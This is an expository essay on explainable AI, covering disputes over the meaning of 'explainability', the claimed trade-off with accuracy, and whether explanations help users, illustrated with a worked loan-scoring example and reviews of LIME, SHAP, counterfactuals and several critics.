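# Explainability in AI as a Contested Concept: Its Unstable Meaning, Its Claimed Cost in Accuracy and Its Value to Users

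## Opaque models, interpretable models and explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making AI systems or their outputs understandable to people. Much of this work concerns predictive models, which are programs that take data about a case, such as a loan application or a medical scan, and return a score or a category. Some predictive models are short enough to read, but others contain thousands or millions of numbers, and even their developers cannot follow how they turn an input into an output. "Explainability" is the usual word for what these larger models lack. Researchers disagree about what the word means, how much accuracy designers give up by requiring it, and whether current explanations help the people who read them.

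The demand for explanations is older than the term XAI. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used hand-written if-then rules to advise physicians on infections. Its makers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that explanation began as a debugging aid, a command that displayed the rule in use. They later added the commands WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a dialogue in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, the physician types WHY, and the program prints the rule that needs the answer. This worked as an explanation because the program reasoned with that rule. A model that learns from data has no such rules to print. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but it became popular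 through DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which launched a four-year programme under that name in May 2017. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes the goal as models that people could understand better and that still predicted well. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha saw an "inherent tension" between understandability and predictive performance, which they illustrated with a notional chart.

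### Training, testing and two measures of success

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans, showing what it knew about each borrower at the time and whether the borrower repaid. To train a model, the lender runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Accuracy on those records is weak evidence that the model will predict new loans well, since a large enough model can store the records it was trained on. So the lender sets aside some records, perhaps 2,000, before training and tests the finished model on them.

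Accuracy is the share of these held-out cases that the model gets right. It can be misleading. If 90% of borrowers repay, a rule that predicts repayment for everyone is 90% accurate but identifies no defaulters. AUC ("area under the curve") measures ranking instead. It is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two defaulters had credit scores of 50 and 65, and three borrowers who repaid had 60, 70 and 80. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order (the 65 and the 60 are not), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

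Held-out data can share the faults of the training data. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out messages. But one prediction they examined rested on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

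### A loan decision worked by hand

Take a lender that uses a scorecard. Every applicant starts at 100 points. The lender takes off 20 for each missed payment and 1 for each percent of annual income owed in debt, adds 3 for each year in the current job, and approves at 60:

score = 100 − 20 × missed payments − debt (% of income) + 3 × years in job

An interpretable model is built so that people can follow its working directly. For example, a lender's model might start an applicant at 100 points, subtract 20 for one missed payment and 35 for debts of 35% of income, and add 12 for four years in her job. The lender refuses her because she scores 57, and any clerk can check the sum.

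If she asks why, the lender can tell her that with debts of 32% she would have scored 60 and got the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give such explanations to people affected by automated decisions. Several such explanations can be true at once. A fifth year in the job would also have brought this applicant to 60, and a clean payment record would have brought her to 77. Wachter and colleagues point out that the smallest change may not be the most useful one, because people can alter some facts and not others. This applicant can pay down debt or wait a year, but she cannot undo the missed payment.

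The lender could also compare her with an average applicant, who has 0.5 missed payments, debts of 30% and six years in the job, and who scores 78. She falls 21 points short. Multiplying each input's points by her distance from the average divides up the shortfall:

| Input | Points per unit | Applicant | Average | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −20 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |
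| Years in job | +3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Debt, % of income | −1 | 35 | 30 | 5 |

This is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit (here, the blame) for an output. Debt has the smallest share, which the counterfactual would not suggest, since a modest cut in debt is enough to reverse the decision. The shares also depend on whom she is compared with. If that person had also missed one payment, her own missed payment would have no share.

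US lenders must already give refused applicants a rougher version of this. According to the 1976 legislative history cited in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, people benefit from learning, for example, that they were refused a loan because they had recently changed jobs. The CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must match the factors the lender actually scored. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

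All of these statements are about the lender's model, not about whether the applicant would have repaid. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that even experienced data scientists confuse the two.

### The same decision from hundreds of trees

The lender could replace the scorecard with several hundred decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (any missed payments? debt above 33%?) that ends in a number of points, and the model's score is the sum of the points from all the trees. In the most common version, the training algorithm adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Anyone can read a single tree, but the sum is much harder to understand because debt may appear in hundreds of questions, and the effect of each depends on answers about other things. The model is now opaque, or a black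 box, which means that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Martens and colleagues class XGBoost, a popular program for building such sums of trees, as both a state-of-the-art method for data in rows and columns and a black box.

Each percent of debt no longer changes the score by a fixed amount. Cutting debt from 35% to 32% might leave the score unchanged, while cutting it to 31% might raise the score by eight points, or by two for someone with a clean record. The lender can still run the model on any applicant, real or invented, and see the score. To make the same kinds of statement about the refusal, the lender now has to rely on such tests.

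For a counterfactual, the lender holds the model fixed and varies the applicant. Wachter and colleagues search for an altered applicant x′ that makes this quantity small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x the real applicant, y′ the score she needs and d the distance between the real and altered applicants. The search repeats with a larger λ until the score comes close enough to the target. The choice of d strongly affects the results. In a trial on law students' records, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have brought each student's predicted grade to the average. A plain squared distance produced answers with earlier grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. When they scaled each input by how much it varies, the grades stayed in a sensible range. For general use they recommend adding up absolute changes, scaled in a similar way, because that tends to alter few inputs. Their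 search works on neural networks because it follows the slope of the model's output. Trees have no such slope, so a lender using them would need another search method. In either case, the lender only has to run the model once on the altered applicant to check the result.

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour around a single case. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case and runs the opaque model on each. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results, using a limited number of inputs. For the refused applicant, the result would be like a small scorecard that applies only to cases close to hers. With 5,000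 copies, explaining a prediction from a model of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop; for a large image classifier, it took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the opaque model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, meaning one that closely matches what the model actually does.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which generalises the division into 10, 6 and 5. SHAP starts from a "base value", the model's average output, then brings in the applicant's inputs one at a time and records how far the expected score moves at each step. For the scorecard, if the inputs are unrelated to one another, the order makes no difference and the result is exactly the table above. For the trees, the order matters. Suppose the model takes off 12 points only when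 an applicant has both a missed payment and debt above 33%, and we compare our applicant with someone who has neither. If we bring in the missed payment first, the score doesn't change until we bring in the debt, so all 12 points are attributed to the debt. If we reverse the order, they are all attributed to the missed payment. SHAP averages over every order, which gives 6 points each. Those 6 points come from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for sharing out a joint effect, and don't correspond to anything inside the model.

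Lundberg and Lee make a good case for that rule by proving that it is the only way of giving additive shares that meets three conditions: the shares and the base value add up to the model's output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. But the exact formula is hard to compute because it runs over every subset of the inputs, 8 subsets for three inputs and more than a billion for thirty, so programs sample or exploit the structure of particular models. *Coalitional strategies for efficient individual prediction explanation* (2021) lists separate versions for linear models, trees and neural networks. Most models also cannot run with a field left blank, so programs commonly fill it from other people's records as if the inputs were independent, though debt and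 missed payments tend to go together. Martens and colleagues add that approximate SHAP can pick out different inputs as important when it is run twice on the same model and data with different random seeds.

### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The counterfactual search, LIME and SHAP all produce post-hoc explanations, in which a separate procedure explains the output of an already trained model. The scorecard did not need them, since its explanations came from arithmetic on the model itself. Lundberg and Lee agree that a simple model is its own best explanation, and offer SHAP for models too complex to serve as their own explanation.

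Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models for courts, hospitals and similar settings instead of explaining opaque ones. Part of the argument is that an explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere could replace it, while any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a reader cannot tell where. This is a strong argument against stand-in models such as LIME's. It is weaker against a counterfactual, which concerns only two inputs, the real one and the altered one, and can be exactly right about both. But a counterfactual leaves a lot out. Wachter and colleagues note that if race does not appear among the suggested changes, that is no evidence that race played no part.

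A model's type does not determine whether it is interpretable. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that no reader can understand a linear model with thousands of active inputs, even by inspecting every weight. Rudin counts a proprietary model as a black box, however simple it is, because its workings are secret. For that reason, defendants cannot inspect COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, whatever its complexity. If the lender kept our scorecard secret, it would be interpretable to the lender but opaque to the applicant.

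### Three claims and what would count as evidence

Critics of explainable AI claim that "explainability" has no stable definition, that models nobody can explain are often more accurate than models people can follow, and that the explanations systems give may not improve users' understanding. None of these claims implies another.

If a regulator ruled that a model is explainable when a clerk can compute its score by hand, that would not settle whether the trees predict defaults better than the scorecard, or whether applicants understand their refusal letters. Leaving the definition in dispute would not change either model's AUC. Accuracy and user understanding are also separate questions. The trees could predict better on held-out loans while their counterfactual letters taught applicants exactly what to change. Or the scorecard could match the trees' accuracy, and applicants given its whole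 formula could still fail to work out how another year in the job would affect their score. In practice, a working definition enters studies of both questions, because researchers must sort models into "interpretable" and "opaque" before comparing them, and must choose a measure of understanding before testing it.

Conceptual arguments and counts of how people use the word both bear on the claim that "explainability" has no stable definition. Martens and colleagues call the search for a "good" explanation ill-defined because the answer changes with the recipient, the purpose and the setting. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman finds that engineers want to control and improve their systems, while policymakers want protection from bias and some say for the people affected. These differences are not enough to make the critics' case, since many useful words serve several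 purposes. The case is stronger where a system counts as explainable under one accepted definition but not under another.

Rudin denies that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and reports that the gap in accuracy is often insignificant on structured data with meaningful inputs. Gunning and Aha wrote that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. Both claims can be true of different kinds of data. Mathematics can show whether a trade-off has to exist under given assumptions, but measuring how common and how large it is requires benchmarks in which the best available opaque and interpretable models are trained on the same records and compared on held-out cases.

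An explanation can fail to improve understanding because it misdescribes the model, or because it is faithful but teaches the reader nothing. Researchers can look for misdescription without users by checking explanations against the model's behaviour. To find out what readers learn, they need experiments in which some people see explanations, others do not, and everyone tries to predict the model's output on new cases. Researchers call success at this task simulatability. Gunning and Aha planned similar evaluations for DARPA, testing the same system with full, partial and no explanations, alongside a conventional system that offered none. They also planned to ask users how satisfied they were. Satisfaction alone is weak evidence of understanding, since a clear, confident letter that attributes a decision to the wrong input may please an applicant as much as a correct one.

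## Conceptual arguments that explainability has no stable meaning

A word's meaning can be unstable in several ways, and each has its own remedy. An ambiguous word, like "bank", has separate meanings, and a writer can fix this by saying which one she means. A vague word, like "tall", has one meaning without a clear boundary, so two people counting the tall men in a crowd will disagree until someone sets a minimum height. A relative word, like "suitable", applies to different things depending on the person or purpose, so a shoe that is suitable for a dancer is not suitable for a roofer. Critics of explainability have found ambiguity, vagueness and relativity, but they rarely say which of these a given argument establishes.

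*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) traces the complaint that explainability has no stable meaning to Kodratoff, who called the concept ill-defined in 1994. It lists half a dozen near-synonyms in use, including comprehensibility, plausibility and justifiability. Researchers also disagree about how the two most common terms, "explainability" and "interpretability", are related. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers think a model with transparent workings is explainable for that reason, while others think that explainable models are always interpretable but that some interpretable models yield no valid explanation. Still others use the two words interchangeably. The best-known critics write "interpretability" and usually mean the aims of the whole field.

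### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton reasoned that either researchers all agreed on an unwritten definition, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined and covered several separate ideas.

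Interpretability lacks a stable meaning partly because people want it for different purposes. Lipton counts five: trust, clues about causes, models that keep working in new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fair decisions. A model can serve some of these purposes without serving the others. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. Yet borrowers can improve their scores by asking for larger credit lines and spending as before, which lowers their debt ratio without making them more likely to repay. A readable model's predictions may therefore still fail once people react to it. "Trust" is also ambiguous. If it means confidence that the model predicts well, a good test record is enough, and nobody needs to understand the model. Understanding may help people feel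 at ease with a model, which is another sense of trust, but without serving any further purpose. On Lipton's account, all five purposes involve a gap between a model's score on held-out data and what people want from it in use.

Lipton then sorts the properties that supposedly make a model interpretable into transparency and post-hoc explanations. A decision-maker can have one without the other. People, for example, readily explain their decisions afterwards, but their brains are not transparent.

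Transparency itself has three meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Experimenters also use this word for how well people predict a model's output. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training works, for instance well enough to prove that training will settle on a single solution.

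Suppose a lender fits a linear model with 1,000 inputs. A clerk who takes ten seconds per multiplication would need nearly three hours to score one applicant. A neural network passes its inputs through units that each compute a weighted sum and apply a fixed rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. If a small network has three inputs and two of these units, the clerk would need eight multiplications, or about 80 seconds, to score an applicant.

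| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, 1,000 inputs | No | Yes, if the inputs are meaningful | Yes |
| Neural network, 3 inputs and 2 units | Yes | Doubtful | No |

Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature, because large ones can be harder to follow than a compact network. The claim that linear models are decomposable, with parts that each have an intuitive meaning, also needs qualification. The weight that a linear model gives to vaccination when predicting flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. A linear model may also need heavily engineered inputs to match a network that works on nearly raw data, and its parts then mean little to anyone.

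Most of this is an argument from ambiguity, and Lipton's remedy fits it. Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify a definition and show that the model meets it. The phrase "reasonable time" is still vague. Lipton plays this down, arguing that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity spans only several orders of magnitude, but that is still a wide range. Three orders of magnitude separate a limit of one minute from one of nearly 17 hours, and the 1,000-input model would meet only the longer limit.

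Later writers adopted Lipton's three kinds of transparency but changed their definitions. For Lipton, algorithmic transparency concerns training. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as understanding the procedure by which a model produces its output, and gives the example of a classifier that assigns each new case the class of the most similar stored case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) similarly requires that the mathematical process from input to output be open to scrutiny. A deep network with published weights arguably meets that condition, but deep networks are Lipton's own example of models that lack algorithmic transparency, so the same model can qualify under one definition and fail under another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three kinds as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable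 and algorithmically transparent. The small network in the table is a counterexample under the original definitions.

Attempts to measure explainability have not given it a stable meaning either. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. An earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from the model's output, while the 2020 study counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Someone whose estimates are always off by one point would do very well on the first measure, but their score on the second would depend on how far apart the options are.

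### Krishnan's case against interpretability

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether machine learning has a "black box problem". She argues that "interpretability" and related words lack precise meanings when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, she adds, nobody can judge whether a technical feature, such as a short list of rules, is a correct formal definition of it.

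Pedeferri (2021), summarising Krishnan's paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, notes an ambiguity about whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the process that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. Krishnan thinks many writers treat an account of the process as if it supplied the reasons. She argues that the causal path from input to output in a neural network does not correspond neatly to anything that would justify the output.

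The distinction between causes and reasons is sound, and it applies to the lender's trees as well as to networks. Requiring an adequate concept before any formal definition seems too strict. Physicists had working thermometers long before they had a good theory of temperature, and they used each to improve the other. But those thermometers roughly agreed with one another, and there is not yet similar reason to trust measures of simulatability.

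Krishnan also argues against treating interpretability as a goal in itself. People usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and they can often achieve that without interpreting the algorithm. A lender worried about discrimination, for example, can compare refusal and default rates between groups of applicants without examining how the model works.

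The second argument does not seem to need the first. Even if everyone agreed on a precise definition, the lender could still check for discrimination by comparing groups. The first argument does not support the second either, since a very vague word can loosely refer to something that is the only way to reach some end. The two are even in slight tension, because one needs some idea of what an interpretation is to say that an audit of refusal rates "need not involve" anything like one. That idea can be rough, however, and Pedeferri quotes Krishnan as saying that the paper makes no "decisive case" for abandoning the concepts.

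So the argument about ends needs its own evidence, and it holds up well where people can state the end exactly. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that researchers on fairness and privacy formalised their criteria and then made rapid progress without interpretability. They add that this method falls short when nobody can write down everything that matters. A lender can test for the kinds of bias it has thought of, but comparing men and women will not reveal that its model penalises people from one town. An explanation might expose a problem that no one had listed, but only if it is faithful to the model and its reader notices the problem.

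Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick" for two other reasons. Understanding may be valuable in itself, and interpretability may, like money, be a means to many ends. If one property helps with fairness, debugging and scientific discovery, pursuing it directly makes sense even if each could be achieved by a more specialised method. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, since money serves so many purposes partly because everyone counts it in the same way, and interpretability has no such shared measure.

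### Defining the term by its tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept much of the criticism. They write that researchers had relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, which does not help much because it leaves "understandable" undefined. Their grading of tests for interpretability is more useful.

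In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with and without a system's explanations while researchers count their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such trials to include explanations written by people as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers measure a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree, ideally after experiments have shown that people can use models of that type.

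Two researchers may well disagree about how explainable a decision tree is if one counts its questions and the other watches doctors use it. If both count questions, they will get the same number, and if both run the same prediction task with enough volunteers, they should get similar percentages. Proxies such as the question count are the easiest tests to repeat but the least direct measures of whether people understand a model. They also do not allow comparisons across types of model. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how one would weigh a model that uses few inputs against one that uses few stored examples.

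In response, they propose a large table with tasks as rows and methods as columns. Each cell would record how well people did a real task with a given method, and a statistical procedure would then look for a small number of factors that explain the pattern. They suggest that these factors might include the user's available time, her expertise, and whether she needs to understand the whole model or a single decision. Researchers could then measure relativity instead of treating it as an objection. The main obstacle is the amount of work, since every cell needs its own experiment.

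### Rudin's reply and the comparison with health

Rudin says that interpretability is specific to a domain, "so there cannot be an all-purpose definition". For tabular data, having few terms is often a good measure of a model's interpretability, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. This measure is useless for photographs, since a model that uses only seven pixels is no easier to understand. For images, Rudin starts from how experts explain a classification to one another, by pointing at parts of the picture. One network built on this idea compares parts of a bird with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to classify the bird.

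Within a domain, a definition of interpretability can be exact. Rudin describes training methods that minimise the share of misclassified cases plus λ times the size of the model. If λ is 0.01, a further rule is added only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Two researchers who agree to measure size in rules will agree on the size of every rule list, but somebody has to choose that measure. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors describe building many candidate models, letting experts in the field pick one, and using the experts' reasons to refine the definition. This is sensible, but two hospitals with different experts could end up with different definitions. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) makes this dependence on people explicit by tying interpretability to a particular "judge".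 *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017) goes further and defines interpretability relative to a target that need not be human.

Rudin defends the lack of a single definition by comparing interpretability with predictive performance, which also has many measures. Researchers use plain accuracy, AUC and a dozen others without concluding that performance is a confused idea. The comparison is only partly sound, because anyone who applies a performance measure's formula to the same predictions gets the same number, and only some measures of interpretability are that consistent.

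Health and intelligence, which also lack a single agreed definition, may be closer parallels. Two physicians who agree on a blood pressure reading may still disagree about whether a patient with well-controlled diabetes is healthy, but medicine can function without settling the question because treatment depends mostly on the readings. With intelligence, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is the main reason for using one word for what the tests measure. The table that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose could show whether measures of explainability follow a similar pattern. If shallow trees, accurate predictions by volunteers and fewer errors by doctors went together, it would be reasonable to treat explainability as one thing. Otherwise, the word would cover separate properties, and researchers would have to name the one they meant.

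On this view, the lack of a single definition does little harm in a study that states how it measures explainability, but it is a defect when someone has to apply the word without a stated measure. For example, a contract might require an "explainable" model, and two competent inspectors could reach opposite verdicts on whether a given model qualifies.

### Explanations that nobody can follow

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think computer scientists created the confusion about explainability by ignoring a long philosophical literature. They apply four established accounts of scientific explanation to a neural network that sorts mammograms by breast density. Its developers trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 images, and in tests it agreed with experts 77% of the time across four categories.

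- On the *deductive-nomological* account, to explain something is to deduce it from laws and facts. List the network's weights and the numbers that encode the image, add the rule that the image goes to the most probable class, and the classification follows.
- On the *inductive-statistical* account, an explanation shows that the outcome was probable. Details of the training procedure and the training images explain why the network is likely to be right.
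- On the *causal-mechanical* account, an explanation cites the processes and interactions that led to the outcome, here the signals passing between units.
- On the *new mechanist* account, it identifies the parts and activities that regularly bring the outcome about, here the units and layers and what each does.

None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from fifty laws that together imply that law. Erasmus and colleagues infer that making a network more complex never makes it less explainable, only harder to understand. Understanding depends on the person who receives the explanation as well as on the explanation itself, so Sally may understand an explanation that John does not. They then define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. In their terms, LIME, which fits a simple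 model around a single case, is a local and approximate interpretation.

Distinguishing explainability from interpretability removes an ambiguity, but it gives "explainable" a meaning that few people who ask for explainable AI would recognise. On the deductive account, a lender who gave a refused applicant a list of several million weights would have explained the refusal. Two researchers scoring networks for explainability would always agree, because every network passes. They would disagree instead about what is "understandable", which Erasmus and colleagues themselves say varies from person to person. Beisbart and Räz find the distinction "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard at explainability, which suggests that they do not mean a property that every network already has. They want to understand the model, and they do not usually start with an explanation that needs simplifying.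 Beisbart and Räz would rather treat explainability and interpretability as the same thing and define both in terms of understanding.

### Karimi's causal ground truth

Without a standard for correct explanations, nobody can say which method is right when methods disagree. *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) argues that the causal model of the system in question is that standard. A structural causal model lists variables, gives each one an equation that computes it from its direct causes, and assigns probabilities to outside influences. One can use it to calculate what people would observe, what would happen if someone changed a variable, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

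The refused loan applicant's counterfactual letter says that debts of 32% of income would have brought her to the 60 points she needed. If she reaches 32% by moving to a better-paid job, her years in the job drop from four to zero, so she loses 12 points and scores 48. The letter was right about the scorecard but did not account for how one change in her life causes another. A causal model that linked pay, job changes and years in the job would have predicted the result.

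Karimi reduces the field to six questions, two each about the data, the model and individual decisions, and counts an answer as accurate and complete if it matches what the true causal model predicts. The first theorem is that the true model is sufficient to answer all six questions, if there are no causal loops and no unmeasured common causes. The second is that the true model is necessary, because any other model gets at least one question wrong. The proof of necessity assumes that any two different causal models under consideration give different answers to at least one of the six questions. Given that assumption and that definition of accuracy, the conclusion follows almost immediately. Karimi denies that the results are empty, and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which nobody ever has but everyone is approximating. That is a fair defence of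 the theorems as a statement of the target, but they cannot persuade someone who doubts that explanations should answer causal questions.

Under this proposal, two researchers who share a causal model will agree on whether an explanation is correct. But Karimi concedes that they will rarely have the true model, and that even unlimited observations can fit several causal graphs equally well. Karimi also grants that no choice of variables is correct for everyone and that the right level of detail depends on the person asking, which is harder to reconcile with the claim of a single ground truth. The proposal therefore offers a standard of correctness, but the choice of what to describe remains relative.

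Causal discovery is easier when the system is the trained model itself, because researchers can change any number inside it and run it again. Karimi cites mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, as a success in this kind of discovery, but notes that no one can grasp an account of billions of parts.

### "Mechanistic" as a later case

"Mechanistic interpretability" had a fairly clear meaning at first but lost it within a few years. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the term in *Mechanistic?*. In the narrow technical sense, the work must identify causal mechanisms inside a network. The broad technical sense includes any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers whatever a particular community of researchers produces, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language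 models.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which he first used publicly in 2020, to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Many researchers then moved from images to language models, where an established community was already studying internal workings by similar methods. The newcomers often came from outside the field, drawn by worries about catastrophic risks from AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. The original technical distinction did not separate the two groups, but the label remained associated with the newcomers. As it attracted money and students, the older community began to use it too.

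Some of the resulting classifications are hard to defend. In activation patching, researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes. One popular guide counted this technique as mechanistic but credited it to a paper that it classed as not mechanistic. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have also since adopted saliency methods, which the term "mechanistic" was supposed to exclude.

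This is another case of ambiguity. Lipton's critics could reply that nobody had yet tried to define interpretability properly, but here researchers had a usable definition, and the term's meaning drifted anyway because the label also marked membership of a group. That counts against the hope that a good definition would be enough to keep the meaning of "explainability" stable.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, have tried to restore a strict sense of "explanation". An explanation qualifies only if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a causal process and makes testable predictions. The causal condition is hard to apply. Induction heads, for example, are components that help a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and looking at what came next. Saphra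 and Wiegreffe point out that they are only part of the process, since a full account would also cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it then produces the "B". Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation of the "end-to-end process", which induction heads alone do not give. But the companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), requires a continuous causal chain from a cause to a phenomenon, and a researcher who took the phenomenon to be the behaviour of the heads could count them as meeting this condition.

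## How researchers, standards and laws use the word

We can partly find out whether researchers share a meaning for "explainability" by reading what they publish and asking them what they mean. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed both papers and people. The team collected papers from six recent editions of three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and kept those whose abstracts used "explainable", "interpretable" or the matching nouns. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to remove papers that were mainly about something else and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the remaining 617. The questions covered what each paper claims to do, not whether the claim is true.

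| What the paper claims | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Its main contribution is a new method | 77% |
| It tests whether explanations are faithful to the model | 56% |
| It is mainly about theory | 20% |
| It proposes a new way to evaluate explanations | 17% |
| It gives a formal definition of explainability or interpretability | 11% |
| It runs a user study | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field has worked in the wrong order, producing methods before settling what the methods should achieve.

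Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the language model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions by hand, and agreed with it on 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. That hardly affects the 77%, but it matters for the two figures of 11%, because a model that wrongly answered yes 12% of the time would produce figures of that size even if no paper contained a definition. The model probably made fewer such errors on definitions, because it found no definitions in papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference added as a comparison. Formal definitions are rare even if the 11% figures are accurate.

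The rarity of formal definitions is weaker evidence of confusion than it may seem. The question was whether a paper claims to contain a formal *mathematical* definition, so a paper that defined its aim precisely in words would count as a no. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a good problem statement need not be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what the method explains and to whom, and they praise work on counterfactual explanations for stating its aim this precisely. Feature attribution has no comparable standard. For example, LIME's results depend on which altered cases count as close to the original, and nobody has said what aspect of the explanation that choice is meant to control.

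The survey also has the problem it investigates, because its figures mix two literatures that its own definitions keep apart. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "explainable AI" for post-hoc methods and treat interpretable models as separate. But they deliberately included "interpretable" in the search, because many researchers use that word for post-hoc work. The language model classed about half of the papers it examined as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations of opaque models.

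### What people who use the methods say

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. The main results exclude the nine of 43 respondents who had used only interpretable models. Of the other 34 respondents, 24 worked at universities and six in industry, so "practitioners" describes only a minority of them.

Twenty-four of the 34 people had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques. In choosing a method, 18 people were influenced by ease of use or good documentation, 16 by popularity and ten by rigorous research. Fifteen people (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed so because the explanations matched expectations. Yet 15 of the 34 said that explanations had helped them significantly, and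 another 11 said moderately.

These answers are compatible, because an analyst can use an attribution to notice a faulty column in her data without knowing how to test whether the attribution matches the model. Twenty of the 34 wanted to understand patterns in a dataset, and for that purpose an expert's view of the pattern may matter more than the model's inner workings. But an unchecked explanation can feel helpful and still be wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. The answers of 34 volunteers show that these experiences exist, but are weak evidence of how common they are. The 16 techniques may reflect a variety of tasks as well as a lack of agreement.

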